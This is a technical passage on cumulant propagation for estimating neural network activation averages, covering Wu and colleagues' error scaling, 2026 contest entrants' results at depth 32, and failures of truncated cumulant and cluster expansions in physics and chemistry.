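When K is odd, a second repair is to keep the cumulants of order K + 1 in which every neuron appears an even number of times. In random networks, the squared size of a typical cumulant of order r falls with width n as 1/nʳ⁻¹, but if r is even and every neuron appears an even number of times, it falls only as 1/nʳ⁻². To reach a squared error of 1/nᴷ, an estimate can therefore drop the other cumulants of order K + 1 but not these. At K = 1, these are the variances. Dropping them leaves every weighted sum with a default variance of 1, although the variance in the first hidden layer is about 2. For a ReLU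 whose input has mean 0, the estimated average would then be 0.399 instead of 0.564.

This is why the algorithm tracks an extra number at every odd K, the sum of the paired cumulants over the whole layer. At K = 1, this sum is the total variance. Dividing it equally among the neurons gives each one a wrong value, but the next layer's random weights are unrelated to those individual errors and mostly average them out. This leaves an error of about 1/√n in each variance, and the square of that error is no larger than the error that K = 1 makes anyway.

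To check that both repairs matter, Wu and colleagues removed them and repeated the experiment. With 4 hidden layers, the mean squared error stopped falling with width, as their theory had predicted, and at width 256 the ablated method was no longer competitive with sampling. The complete K = 1 method keeps improving with width, so in a wide enough network, an estimate that treats neurons as independent and tracks one total variance will be more accurate than an ablated estimate that tracks cumulants of groups of four.

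### What happened as the order rose

In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the width from 4 to 256, the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12, and K from 1 to 4. For each of five random seeds, they took a single network and stopped it after different numbers of layers. They averaged the squared error over all output neurons and seeds. They estimated the true averages by running each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) inputs, which leaves a variance-normalized error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ in those estimates.

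With 4 hidden layers, the error closely followed 1/nᴷ once the network was wide. Doubling the width therefore halved the error at K = 1 and divided it by about 16 at K = 4. The paper also proves this rate for any fixed depth, but only for polynomial activation functions. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. Networks with GELU and tanh activations gave similar results.

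At width 256, how the factorized methods compared with sampling, given the same amount of computation, depended heavily on depth. With 2 hidden layers, they had about 1,000 times less error than sampling. With 4, they had 10 to 100 times less. With 8, they had more error than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs out more evenly than chance, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

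K = 4 fell behind sampling, but it may still have been more accurate than K = 3. Each extra order takes roughly n times as much computation, and sampling also becomes more accurate when it gets n times as many runs.

In narrow networks, especially those with many layers, the estimates were poor and could get worse as K rose. Wu and colleagues leave out of their plots any point with a variance-normalized error above 10. An estimate from one random run of the network has an error of 1 on this scale, so the omitted estimates had more than ten times that error.

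They also tested rare events, where a higher order should matter most. They replaced the last ReLU with a step that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, and estimated the probability of a 1 in networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers. The K = 3 method took about as much compute as running the network 5,695 times. For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, its relative error was under 30 percent.

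Two of the methods compared with cumulant propagation used sampling to estimate statistics of the last layer's inputs. One fitted a Gaussian from the mean and variance, and the other also used the third cumulant, which made it more accurate. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than both, so it had computed the third cumulants more accurately than sampling had. For extremely small probabilities, none of the methods did much better than always estimating zero.

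### When an extra order pays

Wu and colleagues conjecture a formula that covers both the gains and the losses. They expect the variance-normalized error to be at most

c_K (L/n)ᴷ

where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and c_K is a constant that depends only on K. They got the depth part from a heuristic analysis. At width 256 the measured error did grow roughly as Lᴷ once L was large.

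The formula implies a rule for choosing K, though this step is an inference and not a result of theirs. If the actual error is close to the conjectured limit, going from K to K + 1 multiplies it by

(c_{K+1}/c_K) × (L/n)

The extra order helps only if the width exceeds c_{K+1}/c_K times the depth. If the ratio of the constants were 5, the extra order would help networks with 12 hidden layers only at widths above 60 neurons. It would cut the error by a factor of about 4 at width 256, but multiply it by almost 4 at width 16. Wu and colleagues leave the constants unspecified, so finding the real crossover widths would require measurements.

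The rule also suggests that a given network has a best cumulant order. If the ratio of successive constants grows with K, as it does for cumulant series that diverge, extra orders reduce the error at first and then increase it. Widening the network moves the turning point to a higher K but doesn't remove it. The proven 1/nᴷ rate is consistent with this because it applies to a fixed K as the width grows. Wu and colleagues list the reverse case, a fixed width and an ever smaller target error, as an open problem.

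As with pairs of neurons, adding an order raises the mean squared error when the higher orders would have cancelled more than half of its contribution. Including every term of order K + 1 does not prevent this if the higher orders are just as large.

The conjecture also accounts for the results against sampling. The factorized method's computation grows as nᴷL², and that of one sampling run as n²L, so the same computation allows a number of runs proportional to nᴷ⁻²L. Dividing sampling's error by the conjectured error gives an advantage proportional to n²/Lᴷ⁺¹. Each doubling of the depth should therefore divide the advantage by 16 at K = 3 and by 32 at K = 4. Starting from 1,000 at 2 layers, the advantage at K = 4 would fall to about 31 at 4 layers and about 1 at 8, while at K = 3 it would still be about 4 at 8 layers. These figures are close to the measured ones, although both the starting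 figure and the formula are rough.

### Adding part of the next order

Adding only part of the next order can also help. The "augmented" version of the algorithm keeps everything up to order K and adds a carefully chosen piece of order K + 1. At K = 2 this piece is one number for each neuron,

Σᵢ κ(xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ)

This equals the covariance between xⱼ and the sum of all the neurons' squared deviations from their means. It measures whether the inputs that make the whole layer deviate strongly also make neuron j larger. The augmented version also adds a single fourth-order number, which measures how much more the layer's total squared deviation varies across inputs than it would in a Gaussian layer.

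At width 256, the K = 2 method therefore adds 257 numbers, compared with about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants. The K = 3 method adds a symmetric matrix with 32,896 distinct entries, while the full fourth order has about 183 million. The leading term in the operation count rises from 7n³L to 11n³L for K = 2 and doesn't change for the basic K = 3 method.

The error still falls as 1/nᴷ, but with a smaller constant. Wu and colleagues chose the pieces whose omission would cause an error of about 1/nᴷ and that could be tracked in about nᴷ operations.

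Their choice also reflects a symmetry, which probably explains why a partial correction works here. Rotating the coordinates of the previous layer doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian random weights. The cumulants of each order split into parts that never mix under such rotations, and the augmented version adds whole parts. Under random weights, different parts make uncorrelated contributions to the next layer, so adding one part removes its share of the mean squared error even if others are missing. This argument covers only a single random weight matrix. The ReLU that follows mixes the parts, and the weights of a trained network favour some directions.

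### Deeper networks in a 2026 contest

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest on the AIcrowd platform, tested estimation methods on much deeper networks. Entrants had to estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks of width 256 within a fixed compute limit. The networks had 8 layers in the warm-up and 32 in Phase 1. AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas* describes the starting methods, including mean-field estimation, which takes about as much compute as three runs of an 8-layer network, and covariance propagation, which takes about as much as 400 runs.

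The evidence below comes from entrants' own write-ups, which haven't been peer reviewed. The errors are mean squared errors without variance normalization, so they can't be compared directly with the figures above.

Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, ran ARC's K = 2 algorithm on 40 contest networks and measured an average squared error of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ in the final layer. Henry's sampling method had an error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, about 39 times lower. Henry states that an AI model wrote the code and drafted the text under Henry's direction.

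To find the source of the error, Henry replaced one part of the running estimate with its true value at every layer and let the algorithm compute the rest:

| Quantity set to its true value at every layer | Final mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Means | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Variances | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All variances and covariances | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Correcting the means removed almost all of the error. Correcting every variance tripled the error, and correcting the full covariance matrix raised it by two thirds. Henry concludes that the errors in the covariances partly compensate for the errors in the means, so correcting only the covariances removes that compensation. The same thing happens when an estimate includes the covariance of one pair but leaves out the pair that cancels it, except that here the cancelling quantities are errors built up over 32 layers.

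Better formulas for each layer failed in the same way. Given the true means and covariances as input, the K = 2 calculation for layer 32 alone had an error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Corrections based on the true third and fourth cumulants cut the error in single-layer estimates of the mean from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. But when Henry applied such corrections at every layer of the running calculation, the final error rose from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.

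Ten networks with published third-order cumulants provided a cleaner test of partial corrections within a single step. At layer 8, the Gaussian estimate of the next layer's means had an error of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. Adding only the third cumulants in which a neuron repeats lowered the error to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, and adding all of them lowered it to 0.9 × 10⁻⁶. The partial correction therefore improved accuracy within one layer, and the loss of accuracy arises when the corrected values feed into later layers that still carry uncorrected errors.

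*Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), a working draft by another entrant, describes the same effect in 8-layer networks. Replacing the final layer's estimated means with the true ones left an error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. Using the true skewness (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation) as well raised the error to 9.4 × 10⁻⁶. According to the draft, the estimated skewness depends on the estimated standard deviation, so an error in the standard deviation affects the output in two ways that partly cancel. Correcting the skewness but not the standard deviation removes one of these effects, so it no longer offsets the other.

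The draft also reports a direct test of K = 3, in which ARC's algorithm had an error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ at depth 4 and about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ at depth 32, roughly 300 times as high. The conjectured growth with the cube of the depth would give a factor of 512, which is of the same order. Henry's K = 2 error at depth 32 is a little lower, but the entrants may have used different networks, so the comparison doesn't show that the third order increased the error. K = 4 reached an error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ at depth 4 and needed too much computation to run at depth 32.

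Another of Henry's measurements suggests why L/n is the quantity that matters. The participation ratio of a covariance matrix is roughly the number of independent directions in which the neurons vary. Across eight networks it fell from 128 at layer 1 to 5.2 at layer 32. If all the neurons in a layer had the same variance, these ratios would imply a typical correlation between two neurons of about 0.06 at layer 1 and 0.43 at layer 32. The squares of these correlations are 0.004 and 0.19, while L/n is 0.004 and 0.125. The expansion assumes that correlations between different neurons are small, but in this rough calculation their squares grow about in proportion to depth, and by layer 32 the correlations are no longer small.

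This also casts doubt on one of the untested ideas that AIcrowd lists, which is to track all covariances in the first few layers and then only variances, once the neurons look roughly independent. In Henry's networks, the correlations between neurons grew stronger in deeper layers, so this method would drop the covariances where they are largest.

Henry did get corrections to work by fitting them to the errors that the calculation makes as it runs. Henry first estimated some higher cumulants from a small sample of 4,096 inputs, then fitted 16 coefficients for the first layer on 40 training networks, ran the corrected calculation forward, fitted the second layer on the result, and so on through all 32 layers. On 56 networks not used in the design, the error fell from 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁶.

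In effect, the fit scales each correction to account for what the estimate still leaves out, whereas the theoretical formulas would apply each one in full. Henry's pure sampling method was still about five times more accurate, so this result is better evidence about why the estimates failed than about how to beat sampling.

The fitted method had a similar problem. Henry tried to reduce the random noise in the sampled cumulants with a filter that shrinks noisy values. The filter removed 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ of variance from the final estimate, but it also introduced a small consistent bias at each layer. The 32 layers amplified this bias into a squared error of 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, which nearly doubled the total error.

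### More exact covariances

Another way to refine covariance propagation is to keep K = 2 and compute each covariance more exactly. Work in this direction began before ARC's algorithm. According to Wu and colleagues, Gast and Roth (2018) derived formulas that carry means and variances through a network but ignore covariances between different neurons. Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018) added a covariance formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An analytic solution to covariance propagation in neural networks*, gave the full series in powers of the covariance, whose first two terms appear above. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian moment matching for residual networks*, compute both the variances and the covariances between different neurons exactly.

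For wide random networks, Wu and colleagues conclude from their error analysis that exact covariances between different neurons would barely change the mean squared error. The variances do need to be exact, and their algorithm already computes them exactly for Gaussian inputs. The "exact" covariances are also exact only for jointly Gaussian inputs, which are guaranteed only in a network's first hidden layer.

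The contest results are consistent with this. Henry's version of covariance propagation keeps ten terms of the series instead of one. Without further corrections, its error was 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, slightly higher than the 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ from ARC's one-term version, though the two were measured on different sets of networks. In *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation*, replacing the one-term formula with the exact Gaussian result lowered the error only from 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

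In a later result from the same draft, the means were already correct, and replacing the estimated covariances between different neurons with their true values cut the error by a factor of about three, from 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. The same correction had little effect while the means were wrong.

### Trained networks

All the results so far are for random weights. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing trained ones when they used the K = 2 estimate to train a network. They trained a network of width 8 to copy the outputs of a random network of width 16. They estimated the loss from the weights of both networks, rather than measuring it on samples, and adjusted the smaller network to reduce the estimate. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with similar compute per step.

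They suggest two reasons. The second network becomes less random as it trains, so their guarantees stop applying to it. The estimate also has a consistent bias, whereas sampling errors vary from step to step and tend to average out during training. They also note that Fischer and colleagues (2022) had trained small networks with covariance propagation on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. Fischer and colleagues' results show that a K = 2 estimate can be accurate enough to guide training, but they don't give a rule for when a higher order would help.

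ARC expects that in a trained network a few specific higher-order cumulants may become much more important than their order suggests. Choosing terms by order would then keep many that hardly matter and drop some that do. The rule that adding an order makes the estimate more accurate when L/n is small enough would also become unreliable, because it assumes that a cumulant's size depends on its order and the network's shape.

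To remedy this, ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" that identifies the important terms, and updating the advice with each step of training. The advice could be a more structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. ARC doubts that this version works exactly as stated and is still developing the approach. An estimator with such advice would again use a selected list of terms, so its accuracy would depend on whether the list omits terms that cancel the ones it includes.

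## Cumulant expansions cut off at a finite order

Covariance propagation (K = 2) describes a joint Gaussian. Stopping at K = 3 or 4 does not describe any probability distribution, because no distribution has a nonzero third or fourth cumulant followed only by zeros. Some of the cumulants set to zero must therefore be nonzero, and the resulting error depends on how large they are. Physicists cut off cumulant expansions in the same way, and have found that each added order improves the answer in some systems and makes it worse in others.

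### Marcinkiewicz's theorem

For a single variable X, there is an equivalent definition of the cumulants that uses the average of exp(tX), where t is any number. The logarithm of this average is a power series in t, and the k-th cumulant κₖ is the k-th coefficient multiplied by k!:

log E[exp(tX)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + κ₄t⁴/24 + …

The cumulant series of a Gaussian ends after the t² term. Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that no other distribution has a cumulant series that ends, if a constant counts as a Gaussian with variance zero.

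A distribution's cumulants can't stop at the third or fourth order, as a short calculation shows. If X has mean 0, variance 1 and κ₃ as its only other nonzero cumulant, the logarithm of the average of exp(tX) is t²/2 + κ₃t³/6. For large t of the opposite sign to κ₃, the cubic term dominates and the average falls towards zero. But the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, which is 1 here. If κ₄ is the only other nonzero cumulant instead, the same inequality rules out a negative value. For a positive κ₄, replacing t by is, where i is the square root of −1, gives an average of exp(−s²/2 + κ₄s⁴/24), which grows without limit as s increases. But exp(isX) always has absolute value 1, so its average can't exceed 1.

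In *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, Forré (2026) gives a proof that covers every order. For a complex number z with real part a, the average of exp(zX) can't be larger in absolute value than the average of exp(aX). If the logarithm of the average of exp(zX) were a polynomial of degree n, its highest term would dominate for large z, and the real part of that term would reach its maximum in n evenly spaced directions on a large circle around zero. The inequality allows a maximum in only two directions, along the positive and negative real line, so n can't be more than 2.

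Forré adds that having only finitely many nonzero cumulants is not quite the same condition as the logarithm being a polynomial, because a function need not equal the power series built from its derivatives. Having finitely many nonzero cumulants also forces X to be Gaussian, but the proof must first show that the moments of X grow slowly enough.

The theorem gives no information about where the next nonzero cumulant is or how large it is. *Testing noisy linear functions for sparsity* (2019) takes up this gap and bounds how many zero cumulants can follow a nonzero one. If the missing cumulants are tiny, setting them to zero is harmless. For example, multiply the standard Gaussian density by

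1 + κ₄(x⁴ − 6x² + 3)/24

The polynomial in brackets averages to zero and never falls below −6, so this is a valid probability density for any κ₄ from 0 to 4. Its cumulant generating function is t²/2 + log(1 + κ₄t⁴/24), so its fourth cumulant is κ₄, its sixth is zero, and its eighth is −35κ₄². With κ₄ = 0.1, the eighth cumulant is −0.35. At t = 1, it changes the generating function by less than 0.00001, while the fourth cumulant contributes about 0.004.

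### A fourth cumulant of 100

With a large fourth cumulant the zeros do real damage, as an example from Christiano and colleagues shows. X has mean 0, variance 1, κ₃ = 0, κ₄ = 100 and κ₅ = 0. Nobody has calculated κ₆, so cumulant propagation sets it to zero. The partition formula then gives

E[X⁴] = κ₄ + 3κ₂² = 103

E[X⁶] = κ₆ + 15κ₄κ₂ + 15κ₂³ = 0 + 1,500 + 15 = 1,515

The estimated average of the square (100X − X³)² is

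10,000 E[X²] − 200 E[X⁴] + E[X⁶] = 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085

Christiano and colleagues give −8,485 because they use the fourth cumulant, 100, where they should use the fourth moment, 103. The corrected value is also negative, which is impossible for the average of a square.

The sixth cumulant can't be close to zero. For any distribution with the five listed cumulants, the true average of the square above is κ₆ − 9,085, which can't be negative. Replacing the multiplier 100 with 103 gives the tightest bound, κ₆ ≥ 9,094. A variable that equals √103 or −√103 with probability 1/206 each, and 0 otherwise, reaches this minimum.

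An estimator that treated X as Gaussian, ignoring the fourth cumulant, would put the average at 10,000 − 600 + 15 = 9,415. This is closer to the truth than −9,085 whenever κ₆ is above 9,250. Since κ₆ is at least 9,094, the estimate of −9,085 is more accurate only when κ₆ is between 9,094 and 9,250.

The same algebra shows when zero is an acceptable guess for κ₆. A distribution with variance 1 and no odd cumulants can have κ₆ = 0 only if (κ₄ + 3)² is at most 15κ₄ + 15, which means that κ₄ lies between about −0.6 and 9.6. Within that range, the estimate of a square like this one need not be negative.

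The maximum-entropy distribution gives a better default than zero for missing covariances, but no such distribution exists for the higher cumulants missing here. Christiano and colleagues consider a variable that is Gaussian except for a small chance ε of taking one distant value, chosen to give the correct fourth moment. As ε shrinks, the entropy approaches that of a Gaussian while κ₆ grows without limit, so no finite value of κ₆ maximizes the entropy. In a symmetric version with κ₄ = 100 and ε equal to one in a million, the distant values are ±100, and they alone add a million to E[X⁶].

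A related problem arises with six variables when the joint distribution of every five of them is known. A maximum-entropy distribution then exists, but Christiano and colleagues know no way to approximate it in polynomial time. For higher cumulants in general, the only fixes they know of make the calculation exponentially slower. They say that tracking more cumulants kept improving their estimates in practice, but they report no experiments.

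### A series that gets worse with every term

The simplest non-Gaussian variable is a fair coin toss recorded as X = +1 or −1. The average of exp(tX) is cosh t, so

log E[exp(tX)] = log cosh t = t²/2 − t⁴/12 + t⁶/45 − 17t⁸/2520 + …

The first four even cumulants are 1, −2, 16 and −272, and the odd ones are zero. Forré shows that no variable with variance 1 can have a fourth cumulant below −2. The table gives the estimate of the logarithm at each cut-off for four values of t.

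| Highest cumulant kept | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 2 | t = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.50 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 3.13 |
| Fourth | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Sixth | 0.44 | 0.96 | 2.09 | 5.30 |
| Eighth | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.36 | −5.00 |
| True value | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 1.81 |

At t = 2.5 the second-order estimate is 1.31 too high. The fourth-order term, −3.26, has the right sign but is more than twice the size of that error. Adding it gives −0.13, which is further from the true value of 1.81 than the estimate of zero from the mean alone. A value of −0.13 is also impossible, because it implies that the average of exp(tX) is 0.88, and that average is at least 1 for any variable with mean 0. The sixth- and eighth-order estimates are even less accurate.

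The ranking of the orders depends partly on the scale used to measure error. When error is measured on the average itself, whose true value is 6.13, the second order is the worst of the first three, with an estimate of 22.8. But the fourth order, which gives 0.88, is still slightly worse than the mean alone, which gives 1.

The reason for the failure is visible if cosh t is written as an infinite product. With x = (2t/π)²,

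cosh t = (1 + x)(1 + x/9)(1 + x/25) …

and the logarithm is a sum of terms such as log(1 + x). The power series x − x²/2 + x³/3 − … equals log(1 + x) only for x up to 1, which means for t up to π/2, or about 1.57. For larger t its terms eventually grow, although log(1 + x) itself is a perfectly ordinary number. This limit is the radius of convergence. It comes from the complex numbers, where cosh t is zero at t = iπ/2 and its logarithm is infinite. A power series around zero can't converge beyond the nearest point of that kind, even in directions where the function is smooth. Nothing in the behaviour of log cosh t at real values near 1.57 would warn anyone.

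Well inside the radius, each added order multiplies the error by a factor that soon settles near x. At t = 0.5, x is about 0.1, and the errors at the second, fourth and sixth orders are 0.0049, 0.0003 and 0.00002. At t = 1.5, x is 0.91, so the series converges very slowly. At t = 2.5, x is 2.5, so the series diverges.

Averaging independent variables widens the range in which the series converges. Take 25 independent coin tosses and divide their sum by 5 to keep the variance at 1. At t = 2.5 the logarithm is 25 log cosh(0.5), or 3.003. The series gives 3.125 at second order, 2.995 at fourth and 3.003 at sixth. Its radius of convergence has grown to 7.9. A wide random layer benefits in the same way because its higher cumulants shrink with width.

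### Where to stop

Even beyond the radius of convergence, there is often a best order at which to stop. At t = 2 the successive terms have sizes 2.00, 1.33, 1.42 and 1.73. The fourth-order term is the smallest, and stopping there gives the smallest error, 0.66. At t = 2.5 the terms grow from the start, so it is best to stop at second order. A practical rule is therefore to continue only while the terms shrink. *Control-centric quantum noise spectroscopy of time-ordered polyspectra* (2026) applies a similar condition to noise in quantum devices. When the coupling is strong or the noise has a long memory, the paper treats a cut-off as adequate only if successive contributions decrease over the period of observation.

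The rule limits the error, but the best estimate at t = 2.5 is still 72 percent too high. The rule also requires calculating the first discarded term, which in a network takes the most computation.

Another option is to guess the missing terms from the pattern of the known ones. The fourth-order term of log cosh t is −t²/6 times the second-order term. If each later term were also −t²/6 times the one before it, the sum would be (t²/2)/(1 + t²/6). This is the simplest case of a Padé approximant, a ratio of polynomials that matches the known terms. At t = 2.5 it gives 1.53, much closer to 1.81 than any of the cut-off series, from the same two cumulants that gave −0.13. It describes no real distribution either, because it never rises above 3, which is possible only for a variable that is always zero. It does better because this method assumes, correctly, that the later terms cancel part of the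 fourth-order term.

### One spin with many partners

In physics, the cut-off is usually applied to equations that run forward in time, so an error at one moment feeds into the next, much as an error in one layer of a network feeds into later layers. Fowler-Wright, Arnardóttir and colleagues (2023) tested such equations against exact results in *Determining the validity of cumulant expansions for central spin models*. A spin is a quantum system with two states, up and down. In their model, one central spin exchanges energy with N identical satellite spins that don't interact directly with one another. The central spin loses energy to its surroundings, and an outside source pumps energy into the satellites, which also lose some of it. Fowler-Wright and colleagues calculated the probability that the central spin is up after the system has settled.

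The rate at which this probability changes depends on the average of a product of two quantities, one for the central spin and one for a satellite. The rate of change of that average depends on averages of products over three spins, and so on. An expansion of order M stops the chain by setting the cumulants of M + 1 spins to zero. Order 1 is mean-field theory. Since all the satellites are alike, the number of equations at a given order doesn't grow with N (*Many-Body Open Quantum Systems*, 2024), which makes the method attractive for large systems. The symmetry also let Fowler-Wright and colleagues compute exact answers for up to 150 satellites, whereas earlier checks had rarely gone much beyond 30.

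Physicists widely expect mean-field theory to become exact in this kind of model as N grows, and higher orders to improve on it at finite N. Fowler-Wright and colleagues found that whether the first expectation holds depends on what else changes with N. When the coupling between the central spin and each satellite weakened as 1/√N, mean-field theory and the second-order expansion approached different limits, neither of which was exact. When the coupling stayed fixed and the central spin's loss rate grew in proportion to N, both approached the exact limit.

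Mean-field theory fails in the version where the correlations between spins vanish as N grows and succeeds in the version where they remain, so the sizes of the correlations alone don't explain the difference. A correlation's effect also depends on the coefficient that multiplies it in the equations. Even a small correlation can matter if the terms that compete with it are just as small.

For the version with the correct mean-field limit, Fowler-Wright and colleagues also ran the higher orders:

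| Order | Result as the number of satellites grows |
|---|---|
| 1 (mean-field) | Approaches the exact limit |
| 2 | Approaches the exact limit, but has a larger error than mean-field theory above about 80 satellites |
| 3 | Approaches a wrong limit, so mean-field theory is better beyond some size |
| 4 | Approaches the exact limit and is an improvement at every size |
| 5 | The best estimate for very small systems, but approaches another wrong limit |

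The second-order expansion is more accurate than mean-field theory for 30 satellites but not for 100, so checking it against exact results at 30 would not have revealed the problem. It has to be exact for the smallest systems, which contain no groups of more than two particles to neglect. Here it is also exact in the limit of infinitely many satellites, and its error rises and then falls between these two extremes.

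### Why the odd orders failed

Besides being up or down, each spin can point at some angle in the horizontal plane. The model has no preferred angle. In the exact steady state all angles are equally likely, so any quantity that follows one spin's angle averages to zero. But the angles of different spins are correlated, so a product in which the angles cancel can have a nonzero average.

At the third order, the equations contain the average of a product of four such quantities, two that turn with the angle and two that turn against it. If the cumulant of all four is zero, the partition formula leaves three ways of dividing them into pairs. One way pairs the quantities that turn in the same direction, and those pairs average to zero. The other two ways contribute equally because the satellites are interchangeable. The estimate is therefore twice the product of two pair averages, whereas the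 mean-field estimate is that product once. Fowler-Wright and colleagues give the corresponding factors at later odd orders as −3, 34 and −455. At even orders the factor is 1, as in mean-field theory.

A simpler model reproduces these numbers and may explain them. All the spins share a single uniformly distributed angle θ, and each is represented by exp(iθ) or exp(−iθ). A product with equal numbers of each is always 1, so the correct factor is 1. The cumulants of such balanced groups of two, four, six, eight and ten are 1, −1, 4, −33 and 456. Setting a group's cumulant to zero changes the estimated average of its product from 1 to 1 minus that cumulant, which gives 2, −3, 34 and −455 for groups of four, six, eight and ten.

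The same happens with the coin toss. X⁴, X⁶ and X⁸ are always 1, but estimating their averages with the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants set to zero, respectively, gives 3, −15 and 273. In both cases one random choice, a sign or an angle, determines the value of every factor in the product. A large group of factors therefore has a large cumulant of its own, which cannot be neglected even when the cumulants of the smaller groups are known.

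This suggests letting the equations settle on one particular angle instead of averaging over all of them. Fowler-Wright and colleagues tried this at the third order. With up to 26 satellites, the solution did not settle on an angle and followed the original one. Beyond that, it settled on an angle and then approached the correct limit. But at 50 satellites, over a range of pumping strengths, it was still not reliably more accurate than the second-order solution. The exact state of a finite system has no particular angle, so this change replaces one error with another that matters less in large systems.

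The same split between odd and even orders appeared in the Tavis–Cummings model, where a mode of light replaces the central spin. Exact results were available only for up to 20 emitters, and the fifth-order equations became unstable above about 100. In the central spin model, every order agreed when the pumping was well below the level at which the central spin becomes strongly excited. The higher orders were thus reliable in small systems and under weak pumping, and the fourth order was also reliable when the loss rate grew with N.

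### Atoms in a chain and a factoring problem

Kerber, Ritsch and Ostermann (2025), in *The Cumulant Expansion Approach*, compared two systems of a few two-state units each, small enough to solve exactly. The first was a chain of atoms that interact in pairs through the light they emit, driven by a constant field that they later switched off. For six closely spaced atoms, the squared error in the average excitation, summed over time, fell at every order:

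| Order | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 0.0079 |
| 3 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.00017 |
| 5 | 0.000014 |
| 6 | 0.000000002 |

The sixth order includes every possible group of six atoms, so its only remaining error is numerical. The first order took a few seconds to compute, the second up to a minute, and the fifth more than 15 hours. The second order was judged a good choice for this system.

The second system was a quantum method for factoring a number. Quantum bits, or qubits, encode the binary digits of the two unknown factors. The system's final energy is the squared difference between the target number and the product of the factors, so the lowest-energy state encodes the correct factors. The system starts in the lowest-energy state of a simpler problem, and its energy function slowly changes into the final one. Squaring the product creates interactions among three or four qubits at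 once.

Factoring 15 takes three qubits. Mean-field theory, the first order of the expansion, found the right digits, with summed squared errors of 0.96, 0.65 and 0.03 for the three qubits. At the second order the errors were about 1 million, 19,000 and 200 million. At the third order, which is exact for three qubits, they fell to around 0.0001. For 33 and for six larger numbers from 51 to 93, the first and last orders gave sensible results, and every order between them was unstable.

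The evidence for 21 is weaker than Kerber and colleagues suggest. They describe the mean-field result as better than the second-order one, but by their own figures the second order had 16 times less error than mean-field for the first qubit, 5 times less for the second, and 21 times more for the third. The total error over the three qubits fell from 0.032 to 0.012, whereas for 15 the extra order ruined all three answers.

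They haven't found what causes the instability, but they suspect that interactions among three or four qubits set up oscillations that only the highest-order correlations cancel. If so, expansions cut off at intermediate orders include the oscillations but omit the correlations that cancel them. A partial list of covariances has the same problem, but here the error also grows over time.

Their attempted fixes had mixed results. Implicit solvers, numerical methods designed for unstable equations, removed the divergence for 15 but not in general for larger numbers. Adding energy loss to the model did not help. A stability analysis detected the oscillations but gave no criterion for when they would occur. Kerber and colleagues think that using extra qubits to make the interactions pairwise might solve the problem, but they deliberately left this out to study the failure.

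They also conclude that there is no general criterion for when a cumulant expansion is valid. Researchers usually compare an expansion with exact results in small systems, then trust it in larger ones. This would have worked for their chain of atoms. In the central spin model, it would have led to choosing the fifth-order expansion, which is the most accurate for the smallest systems but wrong in the limit of large ones.

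### Cutting off something else

Cumulant expansions usually describe the average over all the random histories a system could follow. According to *Many-Body Open Quantum Systems*, physicists have also applied them within a single random history and averaged afterwards. This may help when the averaging itself produces the large cumulants, as it does with a shared random angle, but it brings back some of the computation that sampling requires.

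Another approach is to use a different statistic. *Constructing, characterizing, and simulating Gaussian and higher-order point distributions* deals with the positions of points in space, where the basic variable is a count, N. Counts can also be described by factorial cumulants, which use the average of (1 + s)ᴺ instead of exp(tN). If N follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, every ordinary cumulant equals the mean λ. The logarithm of the average of (1 + s)ᴺ is λs, so only the first factorial cumulant is nonzero. Unlike ordinary cumulants, factorial cumulants can all be zero beyond the third order, or beyond a later one, in an actual distribution. This is consistent with Marcinkiewicz's theorem because a nonzero third factorial cumulant gives rise to ordinary cumulants of every order.

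## Cluster expansions cut off at small groups of particles or events

A cumulant measures the part of a group's joint behaviour that smaller groups do not explain. A cluster expansion applies the same idea to any quantity that belongs to a whole collection, such as the energy of a droplet of water. It starts with a contribution from each single item, adds a correction for each pair, then one for each group of three, and continues up to the whole collection. Chemists call it the many-body expansion when the items are molecules and the quantity is their energy. Write E₁₂ for the energy of molecules 1 and 2 together. The corrections for two and three molecules, as given in Q-Chem's *The Many-Body Expansion Method* (2022), a page from the manual of a quantum chemistry program, are

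ΔE₁₂ = E₁₂ − E₁ − E₂

ΔE₁₂₃ = E₁₂₃ − ΔE₁₂ − ΔE₁₃ − ΔE₂₃ − E₁ − E₂ − E₃

Suppose each of three molecules has an energy of −10 on its own, any two together have −20.5, and all three together have −31.7. Each pair correction is −0.5, and the three-body correction is −0.2. The single energies add up to −30, the pair corrections bring the total to −31.5, and the three-body correction brings it to the exact value of −31.7. The expansion is always exact once it includes the whole collection, so it saves work only if it can stop earlier.

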